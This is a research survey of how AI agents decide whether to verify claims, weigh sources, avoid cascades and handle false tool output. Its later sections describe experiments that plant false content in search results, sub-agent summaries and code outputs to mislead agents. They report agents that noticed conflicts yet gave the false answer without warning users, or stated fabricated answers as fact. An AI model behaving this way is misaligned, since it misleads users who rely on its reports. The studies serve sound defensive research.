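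Dip and colleagues found that a longer first attempt did as well as the best rule, and of their results this one most weakens the case for verification of any kind. Given twice the space at the start, the model solved 76.0% of the competition problems while using 28% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) in total. An agent designer should probably try a longer first attempt before adding a second pass. It won't help with the supplier's email, though, because the model can't work out who sent it by thinking longer.

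One of the more compute-intensive methods, described in *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate language model to make the decision. This controller reviews what a run has established, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and assigns the work. It judges the value of each option in words instead of calculating it, and its calls count against the same budget as the work. With a budget of 1,200 calls and the model GPT-5.5, it scored 71.5% on a program-reconstruction benchmark, compared with 63.7% for an agent that used the same workers but chose each action in a single call. At small budgets the overhead could outweigh the benefit. This seems to be how the regress usually ends in practice, with elaborate deliberation about checking worthwhile on long jobs and a crude rule better on short ones.

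### Pandora's box

In one well-known case, each check does have its own score. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagines Pandora facing closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown size and a fee for opening it. She can stop at any time and take the best prize she has found. Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, the size of a guaranteed prize that would make her indifferent between taking it and opening that one box. She should open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once her best prize exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

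The resulting order can put an option first even when it is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either of two technologies. Alpha costs 15, takes one year, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two years, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At 10% interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the company should try omega first, because that order has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega fails, the company can still develop alpha, so how badly omega can fail doesn't affect the order. The reservation prices are 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha.

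When every box might hold the same prize, the rule reduces to opening the box with the highest probability of success per dollar. An agent searching a file for a forged document could order its checks this way.

Weitzman warned that his rule does not readily generalise. It assumes that the contents of the boxes are independent and that Pandora must open a box before taking what is inside. An agent that accepts a claim without checking it breaks the second assumption, because it takes an unopened box. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) adds this option and finds that both the order of inspection and the stopping rule may change.

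*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests language models on a simpler problem that allows the same option. Exactly one of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to contain it. The agent can open a box to check it, or commit to any box, opened or not. Each check multiplies the eventual reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. An agent faces much the same choice when it knows that one of three ledger entries is wrong. It can correct the entry most likely to be wrong immediately, or look entries up first, with each lookup reducing the value of the correction.

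If q is the probability of the likeliest remaining box, the best expected reward is

V = max{ q, γ [ q + (1 − q) V′ ] }

where V′ is the best expected reward after that box turns out to be empty. With only one box left, V is 1.

Suppose there are three equally likely boxes and γ = 0.4. If the agent checks one and finds it empty, two are left. Committing then gives 0.5 and checking again gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the agent should commit, and V′ is 0.5. At the start, committing gives about 0.333 and checking first gives 0.4 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5), or about 0.267, so the agent should commit without checking.

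The main text of Ding and colleagues' paper gives a different rule: commit to the most likely box if its probability is above γ, and otherwise check it. Here that probability is 0.333 and γ is 0.4, so an agent following the rule would check and lose a fifth of its expected reward. The rule is correct for two boxes, because one check identifies the right box and checking is therefore worth exactly γ. With three boxes, the agent may still not know which box is right after one check, so checking is worth less than γ and the rule makes the agent check too often.

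| γ | Commit at once | Check first | Stated rule | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.200 | Commit | Commit |
| 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.267 | Check | Commit |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | Check | Either |
| 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.440 | Check | Check |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.693 | Check | Check |

For three equal boxes, the stated rule is wrong when γ is between 1/3 and 1/2. The algorithm in the paper's appendix solves the recursion and gets these cases right. Ding and colleagues scored their models against the algorithm, so the error does not affect their results.

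On 100 problems with three boxes, Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best policy 94% of the time when it had the probabilities and could reason before answering. It did so 23% of the time without the probabilities, and 20% of the time with the probabilities but no reasoning. In one problem without the probabilities, it assumed that the boxes were equally likely when one had a probability of 0.68. An agent facing a real claim also lacks the probabilities unless something gives it an estimate of p, and Ding and colleagues build a training method around such estimates.

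### Cheap checks before costly ones

An agent often has to choose between a quick, unreliable check and a slow, reliable one. It should use the quick check to decide whether to run the slow one. The two-threshold theorem of Kiyani and colleagues covers this case. Their weak check is an automatic score, w, and their strong check is a laborious inspection. The theorem requires the score to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct.

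Suppose the strong check costs 1, accepting a false claim costs 10, and rejecting a true one costs 5. (Rejecting a false claim costs nothing here, whereas declining in the supplier example costs k either way.) For a claim with score w, the expected cost is 10(1 − w) for accepting and 5w for rejecting. Accepting costs less than the check when w is above 0.9, and rejecting costs less than the check when w is below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.9, the strong check has the lowest expected cost. In general, as w rises, the expected cost of accepting falls in a straight line, the expected cost of rejecting rises in a straight line, and the cost of checking stays the same, so checking can have the lowest expected cost only in a single range in the middle.

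A score can be calibrated without being useful. If 80 of 100 claims are true, a weak check that gives every claim a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but the agent would still send all 100 to the strong check, at a cost of 100. Suppose another calibrated weak check gives 50 claims a score of 0.98, 40 a score of 0.75 and 10 a score of 0.1. The agent accepts the first group, which includes one false claim, at a cost of 10. It sends the second group to the strong check at a cost of 40, and rejects the third, which includes one true claim, at a cost of 5. The total is 55. The first weak check lacks what Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, which means that scores are often close to 0 or 1.

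Real scores may not be calibrated, and the mix of claims changes. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that adjusts the two thresholds as it runs. The user sets the highest acceptable rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. Whenever the strong check shows that an answer is wrong, the algorithm raises the upper threshold by a large step if the score was above it, and otherwise lowers it by a small one. If the limit on accepting wrong answers is 5%, the upward step is nineteen times the downward step, so the two balance when 5% of wrong answers score above the threshold. The algorithm adjusts the lower threshold in the same way, using answers that the strong check shows are right.

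An agent that accepts every high-scoring claim never learns which ones were false, so it would not notice if the weak check began giving high scores to false ones. The algorithm therefore also sends a small random share of the clear cases to the strong check. If it samples one in twenty, each sampled case counts twenty times when the algorithm adjusts the threshold.

The random checks allow the algorithm to guarantee, with high probability, that each error rate stays below its target plus a margin that shrinks as cases accumulate. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the claims, the model or the weak check, but the margin can be wide. With 10,000 wrong answers, a random check on one in twenty, an adjustment step of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 14 percentage points, so a target of 5% guarantees only that the error rate is below about 19%. In the experiments, however,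 error rates settled near their targets.

In small sudoku puzzles, applying the strong check to every proposed digit solved 44.2% of puzzles, using 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, and the weak check alone solved 33.6%. The savings were smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores were less sharp. There, the algorithm solved 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, while always using the strong check solved 63.5% with 2.8.

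For an agent that handles payments, the method has a limitation that more data will not fix. Its decisions depend only on the weak score, and its error rates are averages over all cases, so an agent could meet a 5% target while making all its mistakes on the largest invoices. The thresholds need to change with L, as they do in Wang and colleagues' analysis of a single check.

### AMV-Guard in two simulated environments

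AMV-Guard combines most of these parts. When an agent proposes an action that would change something, AMV-Guard uses a language model and a set of rules to list the premises the action depends on, such as a contact's current phone number. A statistical model estimates the probability that each premise is false. AMV-Guard then chooses checks by their one-step or two-step value, revises its estimates after each result, and chooses again. It allows the action only if the expected loss from acting is below both a fixed limit and the loss from declining, and the probability of serious harm is at most 5%. If a required premise is at least 95% likely to be false, it returns the plan to the agent with the evidence, and the agent can propose something else.

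Wang and colleagues ran the method on 640 test cases in ToolSandbox, three times each with different random check results. They compared it with the two blanket rules and with a static version that has the same information but selects its checks in advance. They then tested the core of the method in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps, on 100 tasks with both current and outdated memories.

| Environment | Rule | Harmful actions | Checking cost | Went ahead | Tasks completed |
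|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | Accept everything | 66.67% | 0 | 100% | 68.23% |
| ToolSandbox | Check everything | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% | 74.58% |
| ToolSandbox | Static rule | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% | 72.34% |
| ToolSandbox | AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% | 73.91% |
| AppWorld | Accept everything | 18.95% | 0 | 100% | 35.50% |
| AppWorld | Check everything | 6.32% | 5.600 | 37.37% | 11.00% |
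| AppWorld | Static rule | 8.42% | 2.655 | 59.47% | 30.50% |
| AppWorld | AMV-Guard | 7.89% | 2.090 | 57.37% | 28.00% |

In ToolSandbox, choosing each check based on the result of the last reduced the cost of checking by a third compared with the static rule, with no harmful actions in either case. But AMV-Guard went ahead in only 44% of cases, which matters because an agent that declined everything would also do no harm. Two-thirds of the proposed actions were unsafe, though, and it went ahead with every safe one. The rest of the 44% came from revised plans. In another 32% of cases, the agent finished after the program's feedback without taking an approved action, for example because it found the task already done. A company whose records are mostly correct would presumably see far fewer refusals.

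The 0% also leaves out harm unrelated to false memories. Wang and colleagues excluded 40 of the 640 cases from the figure because the agent had chosen the wrong action or misread the request from the start. The rate of harmful actions of any kind across all cases was 7.03%, slightly above the static rule's 6.82%. The reduction in checks held up with two other language models, at 42% and 59%, but the increase in actions taken did not. The share of actions taken was unchanged with one model and fell from 45% to 40% with the other.

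A further experiment, with more premises and a wider range of checks, gives some idea of what limited lookahead loses. AMV-Guard, looking only one step ahead and without the fallback, made more than one check in 6.8% of cases. A planner that solved the full recursion did so in 38.35% of cases but spent less on checking (2.547 compared with 4.007), probably because it often made two or three less expensive checks where AMV-Guard made a single expensive one.

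AMV-Guard did less well on AppWorld. It again did less checking than the static rule, by 21%, but it completed fewer tasks and still allowed harmful actions in 7.89% of cases. The differences between the two are small for a trial of 100 tasks, and the uncertainty ranges are wide. The trial also didn't test the choice among checks, because each action came with one combined premise and one combined check. It is stronger evidence against checking everything, which cut completed tasks from 35.5% to 11%.

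AMV-Guard can only check premises that it has identified, so lookahead does not help with a claim that the agent has not noticed it is relying on. When Wang and colleagues gave it actions from unfamiliar domains, it found 92% of the premises that mattered, and the rate of harmful actions was 15%.

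## Judging how likely a claim is to be false

To decide whether a claim is worth checking, an agent needs to estimate p, the probability that the claim is false. It can base this estimate on three kinds of evidence: who makes the claim, what the claim is, and whether other sources agree.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, distinguish "who to believe" from "what to believe". They use "epistemic vigilance" to mean the mental abilities that limit people's risk of being misled, by accident or on purpose, when they depend on what others tell them. They see vigilance as compatible with trust, much as people can walk through a crowd without fear of collisions because everyone watches everyone else, usually without noticing. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that people believe what they hear by default and turn critical only when something calls for it. Sperber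 and colleagues reply that people must already be vigilant to recognise when something does. The same argument applies to an AI agent told to check only suspicious claims, because it must look at every claim closely enough to see which ones are suspicious.

A reliable source has to be both competent and honest. An accounting database may contain an old account number without anyone intending to deceive, while a fraudster knows whose account it is and lies about it. Both competence and honesty vary with the topic and the situation. In Sperber and colleagues' example, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Keeping a separate estimate for every topic and situation takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression. An AI agent can keep separate records more easily if its developer gives it somewhere to store them.

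### From a track record to a probability

The obvious way to use a record is to take the fraction of a source's past claims that were false. With few claims this goes wrong, since a source that has been right twice out of two would get p = 0. The standard remedy is a beta prior, a probability distribution over the source's possible error rates. It has two settings, a and b, which work like imaginary earlier claims, a of them false and b true. After f false and t true claims, the estimate for the next one is

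p = (a + f) / (a + b + f + t)

Setting a = b = 1 treats every error rate as equally likely at the start. This gives an expected fraud rate of one half, which is too high for the supplier emails. Setting a = 1 and b = 19 gives the rate of one in twenty assumed earlier.

| Source's record | p with a = 1, b = 1 | p with a = 1, b = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 true | 25% | 4.5% |
| 10 of 20 true | 50% | 27.5% |
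| 18 of 20 true | 13.6% | 7.5% |
| 20 of 20 true | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 200 of 200 true | 0.50% | 0.45% |

The starting values matter a great deal for a new source and hardly at all after 200 claims.

A source's good record lets the agent skip many checks on small claims but very few on large ones. With the $20 phone call and the other supplier figures, and starting from a = 1 and b = 19, the agent can stop phoning about $2,000 invoices after the source has made 13 true claims in a row, but about $40,000 invoices only after 815. These thresholds hold only if the source's honesty stays the same, and a fraudster can send true claims for months to earn trust for one false one.

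### How far a record carries over

A source's past accuracy is evidence for a new claim only to the extent that the same things cause errors in both. A supplier that has quoted accurate delivery dates for ten years has shown that it knows its own deliveries. That record is little help in judging an email that gives a new bank account for the supplier, because someone else may have written the email.

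In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested how far language models generalize from a person's track record. Six models read the logs of two fictional villagers who had forecast the river level for twenty weeks. One villager was right 18 times and the other 10. For a new river forecast, the beta estimate with a = b = 1 puts the better forecaster's chance of being right 36 percentage points higher. The models' estimates of this lead ranged from 15.5 points (Llama-3.3-70B) to 41.1 (Qwen3.5-27B).

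The villagers then endorsed explanations of other events, such as a recurring fever. When the explanation was natural, such as conditions in the goat pens, five of the six models still favoured the better forecaster by 18 to 30 points. When it was spirits from the burial ground, the lead was under 6 points in every model. The models might have considered spirits too improbable for any endorsement to matter. To test this, Guan had them answer as residents of a village where spirits exist, which made the spiritual claims much more believable. In four of the five models, the forecasting record still affected belief in spiritual explanations less than belief in natural ones.

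The task has no right answers about fevers, so it cannot show whether the models extended the record too far. A lead of 18 to 30 points seems generous for someone whose only proven skill is forecasting a river. An agent could allow for the change of topic by counting each past claim as a fraction of a claim, though choosing the fraction takes judgment. At a quarter weight, 18 right out of 20 becomes 4.5 out of 5, and with a = b = 1 the estimate of p rises from 14% to 21%.

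### Whether models use what they know about a source

An agent often has no log to consult and knows only a website's name and what it learned about the site in training. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured how well 13 models use such knowledge, in nearly 670,000 trials. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. They then told the model that a named news site gave a figure, which was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, and asked the question again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in how reliable professional raters consider them.

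A model that weighs its sources should change its answer more for a more reliable site, but the models barely did. They made the larger change for the more reliable of two sites 51–52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rank correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability was 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical orderings. For popularity it was 0.07, so the models relied on popularity about twice as much as on reliability, but not much on either. They were also near chance at judging content. Models with a wrong answer moved further from the truth in 22.1% of trials and closer to it in 21.3%. Larger and newer models generally did better on content but not on sources.

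A model may fail to weigh sources because it misjudges them, or because it judges them well but doesn't use that judgment. To separate these failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site's reliability before answering again. The models' ratings correlated moderately well with the professional ratings, at 0.41. The changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.089 with the professional ratings and at 0.46 with the models' own. Misjudgment therefore explains much of the poor result. Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that failure to apply the ratings is also substantial, because 0.46 is far below 1.

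That last step is weaker than it looks. Even an ideal reasoner would not reach 1, because the right change also depends on how sure it was of its first answer and how far the new figure is from that answer. The 0.46 may also overstate how well the models do, since a model that finds a figure absurd might both rate the site lower and keep its first answer. News ratings are also a rough guide to this kind of question, because a site with terrible political coverage may copy a World Bank statistic correctly.

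A more basic objection is that the models had only the questioner's word for what the site said. A model might sensibly discount all such hearsay, whatever the site's reputation. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini by telling the models that they had searched the web and verified the site's answer, or by presenting the answer as a search result. The correlations stayed between 0.002 and 0.037, with no significant change from the original wording. With 2,000 questions per model, the test would have missed a small improvement but not a large one.

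In a later study, *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) found that hearsay does make a difference to models. Jhang asked models how likely a statement was, then gave them a fact that should make it more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model set-ups, probabilities moved 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less in the expected direction after "Someone said that". For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average movement was about 20 points with this wording and 25 with the other. Some of the difference arose because more answers moved in the wrong direction, so the models were not just giving hearsay less weight.

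The speaker in Jhang's experiment is anonymous, so the experiment does not show whether models discount an unreliable speaker more than a reliable one. It also does not explain away the earlier result, because if a model halves every change on the grounds that the evidence is hearsay, the order of the changes and their rank correlation with reliability stay the same. Jhang does not say how large the discount should be, because the data specify only the correct direction.

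### Weighing the content of a claim

A surprising claim from a good source can still be more likely false than true. If the surprising answer to a yes-or-no question is right only 5% of the time, and a source is right 90% of the time whichever answer is correct, then Bayes' rule puts p, the probability that the claim is false, at 68% when the source gives the surprising answer. An agent that looked only at the source's record would put it at 10%. Similarly, half of the emails that the phone call refuted were genuine.

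Some claims also contain evidence that they are false. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources offered different estimates of a figure such as customer retention. One source disagreed with the rest and backed its number with statistics that were sometimes impossible. For example, it reported a margin of error spanning 0.06 percentage points from a sample of 2,400 customers, when a sample of that size gives a span of about 3.5 points.

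When the models reviewed this claim alone, they identified the impossible margin 95–100% of the time, but in the discussion they mostly did not object to it. Adding valid statistics to a description of the source's method moved the models' estimates towards that source, and adding impossible ones had about 74% as much effect. In the customer-retention case, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the number in only 12–29% of trials, and still endorsed the source in roughly half to three-quarters of those trials. One model wrote that the margin was suspicious but still gave the source significant weight.

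The models' good result on isolated claims needs qualifying, because under the same reviewing prompt they also criticised every valid claim. Their success was in naming the specific flaw, which they did less reliably for an impossible correlation in a public-health example and seldom for an impossible significance level in a marketing one. But Pradhan and Goley found a similar change inside two open models. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could usually tell valid from impossible statistics when the claim stood alone, but did little better than chance when there were four sources in the discussion.

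Pradhan and Goley conclude that instructions to verify statistics produce blanket scepticism, because every model that became less trusting of false numbers also became less trusting of valid ones. But the two reductions were not always equal. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the source that disagrees with them, an instruction to check the numbers for consistency lowered Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.24 and on valid ones by only 0.05. For most of the other models, the two reductions were about equal. The models find impossible statistics much more easily when a claim is presented on its own, so a developer might do better to have each source reviewed separately before the agent combines them.

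### Two sources or one

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is right 80% of the time. If one source confirms the claim, the probability that it is false falls to 20%. If two independent sources confirm it, that probability falls to 2/34, or about 6%, because out of 100 such claims, both would confirm 32 of the 50 true ones and 2 of the 50 false ones. If the two sources copied a third, the probability stays at 20%, because both would confirm 40 true claims and 10 false ones. If declining to act would lose a tenth as much as acting on a false claim, an agent should act when the sources are independent and decline when they copied a third.

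Real sources often overlap without copying outright, as when two newspapers interview the same official. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a formula for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If every pair of sources has errors with correlation ρ, then k sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5 and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of further sources would bring the total above 2.

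A common precaution is to tell a model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on puzzles where two sources each sent three reports and the prompt stated how closely the reports' errors were linked. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports when their errors are unrelated, 1.7 when the correlation is 0.3, and one when they are copies, so counting them once is right only for copies. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their answers, which had been almost exactly right without it, were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 also became less accurate when the errors were unrelated, but more accurate when the reports were copies.

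The best models can evidently do the arithmetic when they know how the sources depend on one another, but an agent reading the web seldom knows this. Shared mistakes are a useful clue. Two pages with the same misprint in an account number probably have a common origin, whereas two pages may give the same correct number because each writer looked it up.

### Agents that repeat one another

The dependence is harder to see when each agent reads the earlier reports before writing its own. Economists call the result an information cascade. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) credits the theory to 1992 papers by Banerjee and by Bikhchandani and colleagues.

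Suppose agents report in turn on whether a supplier is genuine, and there is a 50% chance that it is. Each agent has one piece of private evidence that is right 70% of the time. It can see the earlier agents' reports but not their evidence, and if the evidence for each side is equally strong, it follows its own. If the first two agents report "genuine", the third should do so too, even if its own evidence points to fraud, because it is outnumbered two to one. Its report then reveals nothing about its evidence, so the fourth agent and every later one are in the same position.

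Two agents in a row are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the remaining 42% they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the next two start over. The line therefore settles on the wrong answer in 9 out of 58 cases, or 15.5%. A hundred agents that pooled their evidence would almost never be wrong, but the hundredth agent in the line may see 99 identical reports that contain only two agents' worth of evidence.

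Every agent in this model reasons correctly. If the later agents instead accept the first report without any evidence of their own, the whole line is wrong whenever the first agent is, which is 30% of the time. A single agent can make the same mistake by relying on its own stored notes without checking them. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists storing and reusing unverified claims as one cause of cascades.

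There is some evidence that language models tend to agree with each other even when they are wrong. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that agents built on small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while agents built on large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1%. The paper attributes this to later agents following the first. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake independently. High agreement alone can't distinguish these two causes, but in either case a second copy's agreement adds little evidence that a claim is true.

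Adding a reviewer may not help. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents reading a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The paper proposes that agents record which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections they added themselves. In the supplier line, that would mean reporting "genuine, because I phoned" or "genuine, because the previous agent said so". Later agents could then count the phone calls instead of the reports, and one new call could overturn a conclusion that many agents had repeated.

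### Learning which agents to trust

An agent that works with the same colleagues repeatedly can build up a record of how reliable each one is. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) showed that models do not readily do this. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train small models to answer questions with help from two other agents. One agent had been right in all five earlier rounds, and the other had been wrong in all five. At test time the researchers swapped the two, so that the previously reliable agent gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but accuracy changed by no more than 11 percentage points and sometimes rose. When both agents were wrong, accuracy fell by 30 to 68 points, which showed that the models were relying on the agents' current answers and mostly ignoring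 their records.

The Epistemic Context Learning method splits the task in two. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of each agent's reliability. It then sees the profiles, the new question and the agents' answers, but not the history. Because it writes the profiles before seeing the new answers, it cannot base them on which answer sounds best.

In training, the model gets one reward for a correct final answer and another for naming the most reliable agent at the end of the first stage. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 73.0% with ordinary training, 75.7% with two stages and only the answer reward, and 81.1% with two stages and both rewards. Adding the naming reward without splitting the task into stages lowered accuracy to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable agent from the current answers.

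The method helped most against deception. In one test, three of four agents argued for answers that contained deliberate errors. The small Qwen 3-4B scored 82.2% on general-knowledge questions with the method and 70.0% without profiles. A model about eight times its size scored 75.6% without profiles. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 90% to 100% on science questions without any extra training. When the other agents were ordinary models trying to answer correctly, its score on the same questions fell from 90% to 85%. There were only 40 science questions, so the rise was four questions and the fall was two. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Gemini gained little from the ordinary models because the best of them was a closely related Gemini model with much the same knowledge.

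Trusting another agent was also unusually safe in these tests. The honest agent in the deception test was right every time, so a model lost nothing by following it completely. An ordinary colleague who had been right five times out of five would deserve much less confidence, since p is still one in seven under the beta estimate with a = b = 1. When the researchers again swapped the reliable and unreliable agents, Gemini 3 Flash, now using profiles, lost more than 40% of its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a good record may later fail or fall under someone else's control.

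## How often present AI agents accept false information

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how readily agents accept false claims by planting some in tool output before the agents saw it. They tested 14 language models and altered the output of each of three tools.

The first tool was web search. Agents chose their own search terms to answer 418 factual questions, while another language model rewrote the results to support a wrong answer. For a question about the chancellor of Germany, the wrong answer was either plausible (Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor), unrelated ("11", which is correct for a different question) or an invented name such as Teslan Fengrave.

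The second tool was a sub-agent, another AI agent that does part of a job and reports back. It supplied five-sentence summaries of research papers and novels, but not the texts themselves. In some summaries the researchers replaced a main claim with a false one, for example that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention. In others they kept the accurate claims and added a false one. The third tool ran Python code for arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided its results by the same factor throughout each problem, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

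The adoption rate is how often an agent repeats the planted content in its final answer after a tool returns that content. Agents use tools to find out things they don't know, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean poor judgment. Yang and colleagues therefore also report an override rate, the adoption rate on questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

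| Tool | Planted content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented answer | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Unrelated answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | False claim replaces a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
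| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Models differed widely around these averages. Adoption of plausible search results ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the slightly wrong calculations but 67.7% of the plausible search results, so a model that adopts few false results from one tool may adopt many from another.

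Most of the 14 models are small or mid-sized. Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four larger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the plausible wrong answer 49–59% of the time. On questions they had answered correctly in a single attempt without search, they adopted it 33–40% of the time. The test did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or the GPT-6 series.

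Models are somewhat selective about what they accept from tools. They adopted 56.3% of the slightly wrong calculations when the sign was right and 14.7% when it was reversed. They were also misled more often about facts that change quickly (76.6%) than about facts that never change (59.7%). But answering correctly at first gave limited protection. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several then switched to the monkey Albert II after a search.

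Errors also add up when a task needs several tools. Six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They got over 98% of these tasks right when the tools returned true outputs, but 20% to 26% when both tools returned false ones.

### Noticing a conflict and staying silent

Agents that adopted false content from search or the code executor warned the user in 4.2% of their final answers. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer, and without it the rate is 1.5%.

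The models had often noticed something wrong with the false information they accepted. Nearly all of them made more tool calls when the code executor's output was false, presumably to check it. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. When these models adopted a false calculation, their final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of runs and contained the correct value in 64–73%. GPT models mentioned a conflict in at most 15% of their runs, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, so they may have noticed conflicts more often.

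Yang and colleagues don't establish why a model that has written down the right number reports the wrong one, but their set-up suggests a possible reason. An agent that doubts a product may run the code again. Because the factor stays the same throughout a problem, the second result matches the first, and the agent then has two outputs that contradict its own arithmetic. This is like checking a suspicious email by phoning the number printed in it. Asking the tool for 2 + 2 would have been a better check, because the answer would have been obviously wrong.

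The instructions probably mattered too. Yang and colleagues told agents to use the tool to solve the problem and to end with a single number. A model could reasonably take this as a request for the tool's answer. The required last line left no room to express doubt, but the model could have added a warning above it.

Models also seem to defer to a code executor because it is a tool. When the researchers put the same wrong number in the user's message, six models adopted it 1.8% of the time, compared with 40.2% when it came from the tool. The override rate fell from 39.4% to 0.2%. The source was not the only difference, though, because an agent given the number by a user has no tool to run. For the other tools, the source made little difference. Models adopted false search results 77.4% of the time from a user and 75.4% from a tool, and false summaries 36.7% and 39.0% of the time. A model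 can redo a sum itself, but it has much less to check search results against, whoever supplies them.

Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models just after the models received the result of a calculation. Given one true and one false result that the model went on to accept, the classifiers identified the false one at least 99% of the time. The model's activity therefore contained information about the error that the model did not act on. Shifting Qwen3-30B's activity slightly towards the pattern for false results lowered its adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy from 23% to 29%. A shift four times as strong lowered adoption to 3%, but it also reduced accuracy with true results from 100% to 10%.

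Noticing a conflict may still help. The figures for the Qwen models cover only runs that ended in adoption, so they leave out every run in which the model noticed the error and rejected it. Both Qwen models adopted fewer slightly wrong results from all three tools when they reasoned before answering. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports a similar effect with ordinary faults in files, databases and a web server. Removing the written reasoning raised the share of runs that ended in a confident wrong answer by 8.3 percentage points.

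Across four agents, 6–26% of runs with a fault ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool refused access, agents mostly admitted failure, but when it returned only part of the data, up to 38% of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. Incomplete data looks much like complete data, so the agent gets no signal that it should check.

### What prompts and labels can do

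Yang and colleagues tried three added instructions on six models. The first was to compare the tool's output with what the agent already knew. The second was to verify a conflicting output in another way, such as by rewording the search or using a different method of calculation. The third was to disclose conflicts to the user.

| Instruction | Adoption, search | Adoption, sub-agent | Adoption, code | Accuracy with true results, search | Accuracy with true summaries, sub-agent |
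|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% | 68.1% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% | 63.7% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% | 66.4% |

Yang and colleagues recommend telling agents to verify rather than compare, because the instruction to compare lowered accuracy when the tools were right. In search, nearly all of that loss came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models each lost less than one percentage point. Under that instruction, Qwen3-30B also saw the planted answer in only about half of the questions, probably because it often answered from memory without searching. The objection to comparing is stronger with the sub-agent, where five of the six models lost accuracy.

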